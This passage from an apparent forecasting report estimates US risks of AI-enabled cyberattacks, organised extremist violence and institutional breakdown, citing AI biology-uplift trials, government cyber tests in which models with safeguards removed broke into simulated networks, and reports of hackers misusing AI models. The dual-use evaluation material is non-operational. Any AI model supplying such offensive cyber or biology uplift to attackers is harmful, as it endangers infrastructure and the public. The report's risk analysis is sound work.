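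*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of practical laboratory work. In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent).

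Nine successes are too few to measure AI's effect precisely, so the apparent lack of uplift is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. When the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but this interval also included no effect. The group with AI had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

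*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice. The difficulty of learning manual skills from a chatbot is therefore not the only explanation for the trial's result. Newer models give more accurate advice, so a repeat of the trial with the models of late 2026 might find a larger effect.

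The uplift is already large on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The trial had 57 participants, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies since 2023. Several earlier, smaller studies, including a wet-lab trial of eight people, found no significant uplift.

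The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That gap may not last, because a novice's lack of manual skill matters less if robots can do the handling. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that combine biology and programming, leading models matched or outperformed human experts, and one model wrote and ran a working procedure on a laboratory robot.

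Measured uplift also depends on what a model is compared with. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing rival model. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. A trial like this can show whether releasing Beam would add to the danger, but not whether AI as a whole does. If every developer compares its new model only with the latest rival, each may truthfully report little uplift while the total uplift from AI keeps growing.

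### Cyberattacks in tests and in practice

A cyberattack is mostly digital work, so the biology trials suggest uplift could be large. The strongest evidence of capability comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to fully compromise a small, weakly defended network. By December two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

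AISI spent five months building and securing the Zero Energy network, which, unlike its earlier networks, had no deliberate weak path for a model to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. Its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. AISI said the results support OpenAI's decision to place both Astra models at its "Critical" level of cyber capability.

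Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the test doesn't measure access. A member of the public would first have to get past them.
- The network had no security team. A real company might notice the intrusion and cut it off.
- A setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the test somewhat overstates what they could do from outside.

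GPT-6.2 Astra broke into this network in all twelve attempts, which implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that it would succeed at least 78 per cent of the time under the same conditions. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because every attempt was on the same one. A break-in is also much less than event A, because the attackers would also have to keep the operators from restoring the service.

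Reports of real misuse show AI making familiar attacks faster and cheaper. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few. Developers can see such activity on their own services, but not what people do with downloaded models. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that helps organisations deal with attacks, has a wider view. In November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Criminals had combined cheap open models with tools that security professionals use to test their own defences. One such tool was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

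The NCSC also said that these tools exploit no new weaknesses and give a typical attacker no new capability, but it does see them making attacks faster, larger in scale, more persistent and cheaper. In the calculation with ten groups, cheaper attacks raise the number of attempts even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency has seen, and for now the tools are noisy and easy to detect.

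The number of AI-assisted attacks can rise without the total rising, because criminals may be using AI in place of older tools. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (September 2026) that nobody had yet seen attacks increase in step with the record number of software fixes. To tell whether AI has added anything, an analyst needs to know the total number of attacks and the harm they did, as well as how many involved AI.

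NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want. This matters for event A because a gang that wants a ransom usually has no reason to black out a city for a week. It could still do so by accident, and a hostile government might do it on purpose.

### Defenders use AI too

AI that finds weaknesses in software can help both attackers and the companies that want to fix them. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its central code in a single month. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

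He nevertheless warns of an unprecedented rise in incidents, and his colleague Dave Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. An attacker can use an AI system on somebody else's network and accept that it will sometimes fail or break things. A hospital can't take that risk with its own network, and Chismon thinks autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Organisations also have to install a fix before it protects them. AI may therefore give attackers a bigger advantage against a small water utility with old equipment and few staff than against a large technology company, which can repair its software within days.

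### Setting a range for event A

The historical record gives a starting point for the estimate, even if it contains no attacks. If attacks happen independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). This falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 3/T, which statisticians call the rule of three. Models with serious hacking ability are so new that the rule helps very little. Four years without event A would rule out only rates above about 0.75 a year, and a rate of 0.75 still gives a 98 per cent chance of at least one event in five years.

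A longer record requires a broader class of events. Suppose, for illustration, that no attack in the United States in 25 years, whatever tools were used, has passed event A's threshold for harm. The upper limit then falls to 0.12 attacks a year, or a 45 per cent chance of at least one over five years. The middle estimate shouldn't be zero, because that would imply such an attack is impossible. One common Bayesian method adds half an event to the count, which gives 0.5/25, or 0.02 a year, and a chance of about 10 per cent over five years.

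Near misses can provide a check on this estimate. If there had been five smaller attacks in those 25 years, each comparable to the one on the Colonial Pipeline, and one in ten attacks of that size would normally grow past the threshold, the rate would be 5/25 × 1/10, which is also 0.02.

The analyst then has to adjust for AI with two further numbers. The net multiplier is how much AI changes the total rate of such attacks once attackers and defenders have both used it. The AI share is the fraction of the resulting attacks in which AI gave the attackers substantial uplift, as the definition of event A requires. All the numbers in this table are illustrative:

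| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate without AI | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Net multiplier | 0.8 | 2 | 3 |
| AI share | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Yearly rate of event A | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Chance of event A in five years | 1% | 10% | 36% |

The AISI test supports a higher multiplier, but the NCSC found that ordinary precautions would stop nearly all the attacks it has seen, which is a reason to lower it. Neither gives an exact value, so this step relies on judgement. Official warnings don't settle the value either. The headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, but attacks on power companies are much more common than week-long power cuts affecting a million people.

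The chance of event A differs from the risk AI adds, which is the change in the chance of any attack this large, with or without AI. In the middle column, AI raises the chance of any such attack from about 10 per cent to 18 per cent, an increase of about 8 percentage points. In the low column, AI makes the country slightly safer overall because defenders gain more from it than attackers do, although an AI-enabled attack could still happen.

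The multiplier could change over time. If it rose steadily from 1 in 2027 to 3 in 2031, the average would still be 2 and the five-year chance still about 10 per cent, but the risk in 2031 would be three times the risk in 2027. An attack would then be less likely around the 2028 election than the five-year figure suggests.

The ends of the range are less plausible than they look, because each requires all three inputs to be low or high together. Changing one input at a time is more informative. If the others stay at their middle-column values, using the high value for the rate without AI raises the chance of event A from 10 to 18 per cent, while using the high value for either of the other inputs raises it to only 14 per cent. With these invented numbers, a better record of past outages and near misses would narrow the range more than another test of what the models can do.

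## Measuring armed extremist groups

The record of armed extremism in the United States is much longer than that of AI-enabled attacks, but researchers disagree about which incidents to include. Event E requires organised armed violence for political ends to kill at least 25 people in one calendar year, and none of the usual counts measures exactly that.

An analyst can count groups, members, training sessions, plots, attacks or deaths, and these numbers can move in opposite directions. If prosecutors jail the leaders of a militia with 500 members and it splits into ten groups of 20, the number of groups rises tenfold but membership falls by 60 per cent. Police who start to watch a movement more closely will discover more plots and so prevent more attacks. A group may also train for years without attacking anyone.

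Deaths vary the most, because one attack can kill more people than decades of smaller ones. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. The libertarian Cato Institute nevertheless concludes that politically motivated terrorist killings are a small threat in the United States, regardless of the motives and periods considered.

### Which groups could cause event E

Militias have the best chance of keeping up a violent campaign for months, because they have weapons, training and enough members to replace those the police arrest. But they often recruit and meet in the open, which makes them easy to monitor.

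A clandestine cell is a handful of people who plan an attack in secret. The first arrests may end it, but a single bomb can pass the threshold, as in Oklahoma City in 1995.

Loose online networks are harder to classify. Groups in the 764 network, for example, often require recruits to commit violence or sexual extortion before accepting them. The network has no common plan of attack and often no political aim. Two members who planned political killings together could contribute to event E, but a teenager who stabs a stranger to impress other members would not.

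The definition of event E requires at least two planners, so a lone attacker can't cause it, however many people he kills. This excludes most recent American cases. In *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Zoschak and Keneally (2026) counted 74 attacks and plots in 2025, involving 92 people. Eleven of these people took part in an attack on an immigration detention centre in Alvarado, Texas, and five in a plot in Michigan. That leaves about 76 people for the other 72 incidents, so nearly all of those involved one person. Only 12 attackers had ties to a specific group, and six of them supported the Islamic State.

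Fifty people died in these incidents. Attackers who apparently acted alone killed at least 31 of them: 14 in New Orleans, six in attacks on schools, four at an office building in Manhattan, and seven in four smaller shootings. Organised groups therefore killed at most 19 people, and probably far fewer, so by ISD's count event E did not happen in 2025.

### The United States in 2025 and 2026

The US federal government publishes no comprehensive database of domestic terrorism (Yousef 2025, *A report claims left-wing terrorism is rising*), so researchers have to build their own. ISD looks for planned violence with signs of extremism or online radicalisation. START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, gives its figures in *August News*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has a third dataset, whose totals appear in WaterISAC's *Center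 for Strategic and International Studies*, a summary for water companies.

| Source | What it counts | Total in 2025 | Deaths in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoschak and Keneally | Attacks and plots with signs of extremism or online radicalisation | 74, up from 58 | 50, about four times as many as in 2024 |
| START | Terrorist attacks and plots | 332, up from 235 | 42, up from 10 |
| WaterISAC, citing CSIS | Terrorist attacks | 40, up from 2024 | 31, up from 2024 |

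All three show an increase. The death tolls depend heavily on the New Orleans attack, though without it START's figure would still have risen from 10 to 28. In January 2025, ISD improved its system for finding incidents, which may explain some of the increase it recorded.

*Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States* (Kane, 2026) explains that START's database also covers premeditated hate crimes and attacks on schools and workplaces. With those included, START's *June News* reports 491 deaths from 2023 to 2025, or about 164 a year. An analyst who used that figure for event E would mostly be counting other kinds of violence.

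According to Fox News' account of their 2026 assessment, American intelligence agencies consider lone attackers the most likely terrorist threat in the United States and judge that the Islamic State and Al Qaeda have lost much of their ability to carry out complex attacks. CSIS's *Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2026* (2026) describes a mixture of formal groups, loose networks and individuals, with no single paramount threat. *Iran War's Secondary Effects Shape 2026 US Violent Extremism* (2026), by the company Recorded Future, is more alarming. It reports a substantial increase since July 2025 in mass-casualty attacks and plots by Islamic State supporters, as well as more assassinations and attempted assassinations by anti-government extremists.

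Official figures on extremism are easy to misread. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Foreign, Domestic, and Homegrown Violent Extremism* (2025) lists more than 60 American cases since April 2021 with links to foreign terrorist organisations. It also attributes 61 per cent of antisemitic incidents worldwide in the first eight months of 2025 to the far left, but this figure does not measure the far left's share of American attacks. Beck and Ware (2026), in *At a Mosque in San Diego, Trump's Counterterrorism Strategy Falls Flat*, argue that the Trump administration's counterterrorism strategy puts political rhetoric ahead of an accurate account of the threat.

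The most recent evidence on militias is *U.S. Militias Seek to Rebuild Through Local Networks and Online Recruitment* (2026), published the week before the midterm elections by the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism (GPAHE), an advocacy group. It reports that militias are again meeting, training and recruiting on Facebook and Instagram, often under the name of emergency response groups. An Arizona group that watched ballot boxes in 2022 has started organising again, but the Oath Keepers, one of the best-known militias, are struggling to rebuild. GPAHE campaigns against such groups and so has a reason to stress the danger, which makes its admission about the Oath Keepers more credible. However, recruiting posts don't show how many people join.

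### The dispute over left-wing attacks

In September 2025, two weeks after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Daniel Byman and Riley McCabe published *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (CSIS, 2025). They counted five left-wing attacks and plots between 1 January and 4 July 2025 and only one right-wing attack, the first time in more than 30 years that left-wing incidents had outnumbered right-wing ones. Their count quickly reached the White House. Byman and McCabe also noted that left-wing violence had risen from a very low level and was much less deadly. Over the past decade, left-wing attacks had killed 13 people, right-wing attacks 112 and jihadist attacks 82.

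Jensen and Cooter (2025), in *Correctly Assessing U.S. Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence*, objected that five cases were too few to establish a trend and that a few events could erase the finding. They compared the five cases with a far-right average of about 20 incidents a year.

Some of the five are also debatable. In one, a woman with two Molotov cocktails turned herself in to police on the National Mall, saying she had meant to kill senior officials. In another, somebody burned 11 New York police cars, a case that the terrorism researcher Jacob Ware told Yousef he might not have included. Byman and McCabe left out more than 20 attacks on Tesla cars and buildings, which they considered economic vandalism, and classed three attacks connected with Israel and Palestine as ethnonationalist. Depending on these decisions, the left-wing total for the half-year could be three, five, eight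 or more than 28.

Left-wing incidents averaged four a year from 2016 to 2024, or two per half-year. If incidents happen independently at that rate, the number in a half-year follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly k is e^(−2) × 2^k / k!. The chance of five or more is about 5 per cent, so five incidents are some evidence of a real increase. Removing two cases leaves three, and the chance of three or more is 32 per cent, so three would be almost no evidence.

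Luck is a much less likely explanation for the fall in right-wing incidents. If they had continued at 20 a year, the chance of seeing one or none in half a year would be about 1 in 2,000. This supports Byman's remark to Yousef that the right-wing decline was the more striking result, although some attackers' motives may have been unclear when he and McCabe counted the incidents. Byman and McCabe suggest that prosecutions after January 2021 weakened the movement, and that some extremists saw less need for violence once the government had adopted policies they wanted.

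Whether violence appears to rise or fall can depend on how researchers define it. Suppose activists burned 12 empty buildings a year in one decade and attacked people twice a year. In the next decade, they burned three buildings a year and attacked people five times a year. A researcher who includes property damage would find that violence fell from 14 incidents a year to eight, while one who counts only attacks on people would find that it rose from two to five.

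CSIS's incident totals differ greatly between versions of its dataset. HSToday reports that CSIS's 2020 data contained 893 incidents from 1994 to May 2020, including 222 left-wing ones. The 2025 version covers five more years but contains only 750 incidents, and its yearly averages imply fewer than about 80 left-wing ones. CSIS's *U.S. Terrorism Incidents Dataset* (2026) warns that users may be unable to reproduce earlier figures from the current data. Totals from different versions therefore cannot reliably be combined to show a trend.

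Complaints also came from the right. In *Top study exaggerating threat of right-wing extremism draws data from the SPLC*, the Washington Examiner objected that CSIS had left out most of the violence in the 2020 riots. Byman and McCabe (2025), in *The Difficulty of Coding Terrorism*, conceded that critics who warned about small numbers and inconsistent definitions "are not wrong". They listed 11 recurring difficulties, including attackers with incoherent motives and police who search harder for some kinds of plot than others. They exclude most riots because riots are usually spontaneous, but they include planned attacks carried out under cover of a riot.

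Later figures support a modest version of their original claim. Zoschak and Keneally, using different rules, found seven incidents linked to traditionally left-wing causes in all of 2025, up from two in 2024. HSToday's *The Left-Wing Threat*, which examines 556 far-left cases, found no simple surge or decline.

The dispute matters less for event E than it did in Washington, because event E covers every ideology. The six incidents in the original comparison killed two people in total, so reclassifying them would not bring the year any closer to 25 deaths.

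### How dangerous are the militias?

People who consider militias a serious danger can point to their membership. *A Mole Infiltrated the Highest Ranks of American Militias* (Kaplan, 2025) is about John Williams, a wilderness survival trainer who spent two years undercover in right-wing militias. The leaders he met included doctors, career police officers and government lawyers. When one man proposed assassinating politicians, the others debated the logistics.

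Some left-wing groups also train with weapons. According to Zoschak and Keneally, several of those accused of the Alvarado attack were current or former members of a chapter of the John Brown Gun Club, which calls itself a community defence organisation. The attackers allegedly used fireworks and vandalism to draw officers outside, and at least two then opened fire from hiding.

The same attack can also support the view that such groups are mostly weak. At least 11 people took part, with rifles, body armour and radios, but they wounded only one officer and killed nobody. Williams, who was working against the militias, became one militia's top commander in Utah and sabotaged its secret operations. Federal prosecutors charged more than 1,000 people over the attack on the Capitol, including many leaders of the Oath Keepers and the Proud Boys. Byman and McCabe describe violent movements on both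 left and right as decentralised, with no agreed priorities among targets.

Williams, an amateur, penetrated a militia without telling the police or the FBI, so his success doesn't mean that the authorities know its plans. Members who work in law enforcement could also warn the militia of an investigation.

The 2025 figures suggest that militias commit few political killings in an ordinary year. They are much weaker evidence about a year with a disputed presidential election, when members who have only trained might decide to fight. CSIS warns that right-wing terrorism could return quickly if people claim the 2028 election was stolen. The low recent death toll therefore supports a low estimate for event E in most years, but it doesn't rule out a sudden rise.

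### Setting a range for event E

The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 and the attacks of 11 September 2001 would both have met the definition of event E. This illustration assumes that no other year from 1976 to 2025 qualifies. Adding half an event, as for event A, gives a rate of 2.5/50, or 0.05 a year, and a 22 per cent chance of event E in five years.

An analyst interested only in groups based in the United States would leave out 2001, which lowers the rate to 1.5/50, or 0.03 a year, and the five-year chance to 14 per cent. If she also starts the record in 1996, because policing changed after the Oklahoma City bombing, no year qualifies. The rate is then 0.5/30, or about 0.017 a year, and the five-year chance is 8 per cent. She has to make these choices before looking at recent trends, or she may pick the record that gives the answer she expects.

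The next step is to adjust for present conditions. The increase in attacks in 2025 and the signs that militias are reorganising are reasons to raise the rate. The small number of deaths from organised attacks is a reason to lower it. All the numbers in this table are illustrative:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate from the record | 0.017 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Adjustment for present conditions | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
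| Yearly rate of event E | 0.0085 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Chance of event E in five years | 4% | 14% | 39% |

Foiled plots provide a check on these estimates. In START's data, 42.3 per cent of plots were stopped in time, often after a tip from family or the community, according to Seldon's *Report Tracks Nearly 3,000 Terrorism and Targeted Violence Incidents Across U.S*. Police probably stop a larger share of big conspiracies, because more people know about them and could reveal them. Suppose, again for illustration, that a group forms a plot capable of killing 25 people once every two years, and that police stop 94 per cent of such plots. The rate of successful attacks is then 0.5 × 0.06, or 0.03 a year, the same as the middle estimate. If police stopped only 88 per cent, that rate would double, but the number of arrests would barely change.

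The risk is also unlikely to be the same in all five years. *The Terrorism Threat to the 2026 Midterm Elections* (McCabe, 2026) found that terrorists had targeted American elections in each of the past several cycles. An analyst might therefore assign more of the five-year risk to the months between the 2028 campaign and the January 2029 inauguration, when the transfer of power could also fail.

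## Measuring political instability and institutional breakdown

Event I, institutional breakdown, means either a failed transfer of presidential power or open defiance of a final court ruling. Evidence about its likelihood comes mostly from research on "political instability", a phrase that covers at least five different things:

- Polarisation is hostility between political camps. A bitterly divided country can go on holding elections and obeying its courts for decades.
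- Democratic decline is the loss of fair elections, civil liberties or limits on the government. An elected government can cause it without any violence.
- Unrest means protests, strikes and riots.
- Loss of state capacity means that the government becomes less able to collect taxes, keep order or run services.
- Civil war is sustained fighting between a government and organised opponents.

A country can have one kind of political instability without the others. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) lists 141 episodes of instability worldwide between 1955 and 2003. It includes Britain for an ethnic war from 1971 to 1982, the worst years of the Northern Ireland conflict, although Britain's elections and courts kept working. It includes France for a change of regime in 1958 that happened without a civil war. But 71 of the episodes, about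 half, combined several kinds of instability that overlapped or closely followed one another.

### Ratings of American democracy

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, rates 179 countries on a scale from 0 to 1. Typically, five or more specialists on each country score features such as media censorship and election violence, and V-Dem combines the scores into indices. On the Liberal Democracy index, which covers elections, civil liberties and limits on executive power, the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025 and ranked 51st. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly country scores since 1789 were a larger drop from the year before. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) no longer classes the country as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over 50 years.

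The 2025 score has a 68 per cent uncertainty interval of 0.51 to 0.62. It contains almost no new information about elections, because V-Dem reassesses its election indicators only in election years. The largest falls were in freedom of expression, the rule of law and limits on the executive, so they are more relevant to the risk that the government defies a court than to the risk of a failed transfer of power.

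Bright Line Watch surveys political scientists several times a year. In *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), it reports that 568 of them gave American democracy an average rating of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 in July 2026, compared with 67 in November 2024 and a low of 53 in April 2025. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), which covers July to October 2026, rates one area of American democracy as stable, five as under pressure and two as of serious concern.

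These ratings all depend on judgement, and experts with similar training may make the same mistakes. Bright Line Watch has found that its experts' forecasts tend to be too pessimistic, so it also publishes a corrected version. More importantly, a rating is not a probability, so a score of 60 out of 100 doesn't mean the country has a 40 per cent chance of institutional breakdown.

Forecasts of specific events are easier to use. Bright Line Watch and the forecasting platform Metaculus keep a list of possible threats to democracy, each with written rules for deciding whether it has happened. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events listed for 2025–2026 had occurred, including a federal court holding part of the executive branch in contempt. None of the 11 amounts to event I, but some are steps towards it.

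### What the November 2026 midterms showed

Pew Research Center (2026) found that 55 per cent of Americans were confident before the midterm elections that officials would run them fairly and accurately, down from 61 per cent before the 2024 election. State and local officials had spent months preparing for federal interference. *After months of anxiety over Trump administration's tactics, voting runs smoothly* (Huseman, 2026) reports only ordinary problems on election day, such as flooded polling places and a programming error in one New York county.

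In the 2026 midterms, Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). President Trump accepted his party's losses within two days, according to Reuters' *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses* (2026). However, Crosscheck's *Trump’s 2026 Midterm Fraud Claims Are Contradicted by Courts and Auditors* (2026) reports that he also claimed fraud, and that courts and auditors found no support for his claims.

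The most direct challenge to a result came from the Justice Department, which sued over the certification of Alaska's Senate race. A judge dismissed the suit two days before the election, according to America 2.0's tracker *120th Congress* (2026). The department appealed but later dropped the case as moot, according to ABC News' *DOJ dropping Alaska midterms Senate certification lawsuit, saying case is 'moot'* (2026). As of 5 November, America 2.0's tracker had found no county refusing to certify.

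Frances Lee, a political scientist who had predicted a normal midterm, concluded that she had been "too cautious" in her optimism. In an interview, *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee, 2026), she said that turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century and that gerrymandering had failed to protect the party in power. Okafor disagrees, arguing in *What the Midterms Taught Us About the State of America's Democracy* (2026) that American democracy remains "in the red".

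Lee's evidence is good on the question she was testing, whether voters could still punish an unpopular president, but weaker on event I. Trump's own office was not at stake, and the Democrats' margin was so large that overturning one or two races would have achieved nothing. The losing side would have much more to gain from blocking the result of a close presidential election in 2028.

### Forecasts of armed conflict

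The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, or ViEWS, is a computer model that produces monthly forecasts of armed conflict up to three years ahead. According to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that developed it with Uppsala University, the five places with the most expected battle deaths in 2026 are Ukraine, Israel and Palestine, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria. The forecast for Ukraine is more than 28,000 deaths.

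The United States is nowhere near that list, but it features in *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares, 2025), which asked foreign policy experts which conflicts to watch. According to The News' *Conflicts to watch in 2026*, the survey's most pressing group included growing political violence and popular unrest in the United States. In April 2026, the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (2026) reported that the risk of American political violence had risen in 2025 and was still getting worse.

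These findings are compatible because ViEWS forecasts deaths in fighting that involves a government, while the experts also considered threats, assassinations and riots. Neither is a forecast of event I. If a president stayed in office unlawfully without any fighting, there would be no battle deaths.

### The Political Instability Task Force model

The best-known attempt to forecast several kinds of instability at once is the model Goldstone and colleagues built for the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. They counted civil wars, genocides and "adverse regime changes" as instability. A conflict qualified as a civil war if it killed at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year. An adverse regime change was a collapse of central authority or a sudden shift away from democracy. One sign of such a shift was a fall of six or more points within three years on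 the Polity scale, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy).

Instability began in only 1.9 per cent of country-years (a country-year is one country in one year). Because onsets were so rare, Goldstone and colleagues borrowed a method from medicine, where researchers compare people who had a heart attack with similar people who didn't. For each of 117 onsets, they randomly chose three countries from the same region that were stable at the time, and compared data for all four from two years before the onset. If instability began in an African country in 1969, for example, they compared its 1967 data with 1967 data for three stable African countries.

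The final model needed only four variables:

- the type of regime, in five categories
- infant mortality, relative to the world average
- whether four or more neighbouring countries had major armed conflicts
- whether the state discriminated heavily against a minority

Regime type mattered most. The type at highest risk of instability was a "partial democracy with factionalism", in which elections are competitive but flawed, and hostile blocs treat politics as winner-take-all. Its odds of instability were about 37 times those of a full autocracy (95 per cent interval 13.5 to 101). The odds for full democracies did not differ significantly from those for full autocracies.

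The researchers set the model's alarm threshold so that it missed onsets and raised false alarms at the same rate. It then correctly classified about 82 per cent of both the onsets and the stable cases. They also tested it on the whole world from 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data to calculate each year's risks. Of 21 onsets, 18 came in countries that the model had ranked in the riskiest fifth two years before.

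That test was a little easier than real forecasting, because the researchers already had most of those onsets in their data when they chose the four variables. Only four of the 21 onsets were new, and the model ranked three of these in the riskiest fifth. *Political Instability Prediction Model's Accuracy Declined After 2004*, a summary of a later re-examination, reports a significant fall in performance that the Arab uprisings only partly explain, and suggests that the causes of instability have changed.

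### Why most alarms are false

A model that is right 80 per cent of the time can still be wrong in most of its warnings. Suppose that 2 per cent of countries have an onset, and that the model is right for 80 per cent of the onsets and 80 per cent of the non-onsets. Among 1,000 countries there would be 20 onsets, and the model would give an alarm for 16 of them. It would also give false alarms for 20 per cent of the other 980, which is 196. The share of correct alarms is

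16 / (16 + 196) = 7.5 per cent.

The Task Force's worldwide test gave almost the same result. Instability followed in 18 of the 251 country-years in the riskiest fifth, or 7.2 per cent, and in three of the other 995, or 0.3 per cent. A country with an alarm was thus about 24 times as likely to have an onset as one without, but 13 out of 14 alarms were false.

The medical method can hide this problem. The researchers built the matched sample so that a quarter of its cases were onsets, and 87 per cent of the cases in its riskiest tenth led to instability. In the worldwide test, the riskiest tenth had 14 onsets in roughly 125 country-years, or 11 per cent. Anyone who quoted 87 per cent as the risk for a real country would overstate that risk about eightfold.

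### Vreeland's criticism

The political scientist James Vreeland argued in 2008 that using Polity's measure to predict civil war was partly circular. Polity's coders consider low-level violence, such as attacks that intimidate voters, when they decide whether a country is factional, so the measure already partly reflects violence. When Vreeland removed the affected parts of the Polity score, the link between intermediate regimes and civil war disappeared.

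Goldstone and colleagues replied by adding separate measures of protest and violence to their model. If factionalism were only a stand-in for existing unrest, its effect should have shrunk, but it hardly changed. This answers the narrow version of the criticism well, but coders who already knew a country had collapsed may still have been quicker to see factions in its earlier politics.

### The argument about an American civil war

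The United States has low infant mortality by world standards and only two land neighbours, so its risk in the Task Force model depends mainly on its regime type. Goldstone and colleagues classed all OECD members, including the United States, as full democracies. Barbara Walter, a political scientist who served on the Task Force, thinks the United States has since moved towards the dangerous middle ground between democracy and autocracy.

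In *How Civil Wars Start* (2022), Walter noted that Polity had lowered the US score to +5 at the end of 2020, when Trump was trying to overturn his election defeat. That put the country in the range from −5 to +5 that marks an "anocracy", a regime between democracy and autocracy. American parties were also dividing by race and religion, which she considers the other main warning sign of civil war. She expects a modern civil war to consist of years of terrorism and guerrilla attacks, with no front lines. In interviews she has put the risk for countries with both warning signs at about 4 per cent a year, which compounds to about 18 per cent over five years (1 − 0.96⁵).

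Many of her colleagues disagreed. Josh Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, wrote in January 2022 that he knew many scholars of civil war and that very few of them thought the country was on the brink of one. The Polity score is weak evidence for the warning because it returned to +8 in 2021. The fall from +10 to +5 was also one point short of the Task Force's threshold for an adverse regime change. Goldstone and colleagues had already stopped using the "anocracy" band because it groups together very different regimes. Vreeland's criticism applies here too if coders lowered the American score partly because of political violence.

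The level of violence is another reason for doubt. ACLED, which monitors political violence and protest, counted 42 deaths in the United States in 2025, according to Ryan-C, who set a question on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open. The Task Force's definition of civil war requires at least 100 deaths a year in conflicts that involve state forces.

Even a country with a 4 per cent yearly risk of civil war would usually get through five years without one, so the quiet years since 2022 don't refute Walter. The better objection is that 4 per cent is an average for countries that mostly have little in common with the United States. The Irish writer Fintan O'Toole worried about the effect of such warnings, recalling that talk of inevitable civil war in 1970s Ireland had encouraged armed groups to prepare for one.

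### Turchin's structural-demographic theory

Peter Turchin, whose account of frustrated elites Bales used, studies pressures that build up over decades. He developed his structural-demographic theory from Goldstone's earlier work on revolutions. Ordinary people become easier to mobilise when their wages fall behind the growth of the economy. "Elite overproduction" leaves too many ambitious people competing for too few powerful positions, and some of the losers turn against the system. A government with large debts and little public trust is then less able to buy off its opponents or suppress them. Turchin multiplies the three pressures together:

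political stress = mass mobilisation × elite competition × state fiscal distress

If each of the three pressures rises by half, their product rises to 1.5³, or about 3.4 times its old level, while their sum would rise by only half. By multiplying the pressures, the formula assumes that they strengthen one another, so it can't be used as evidence that they do.

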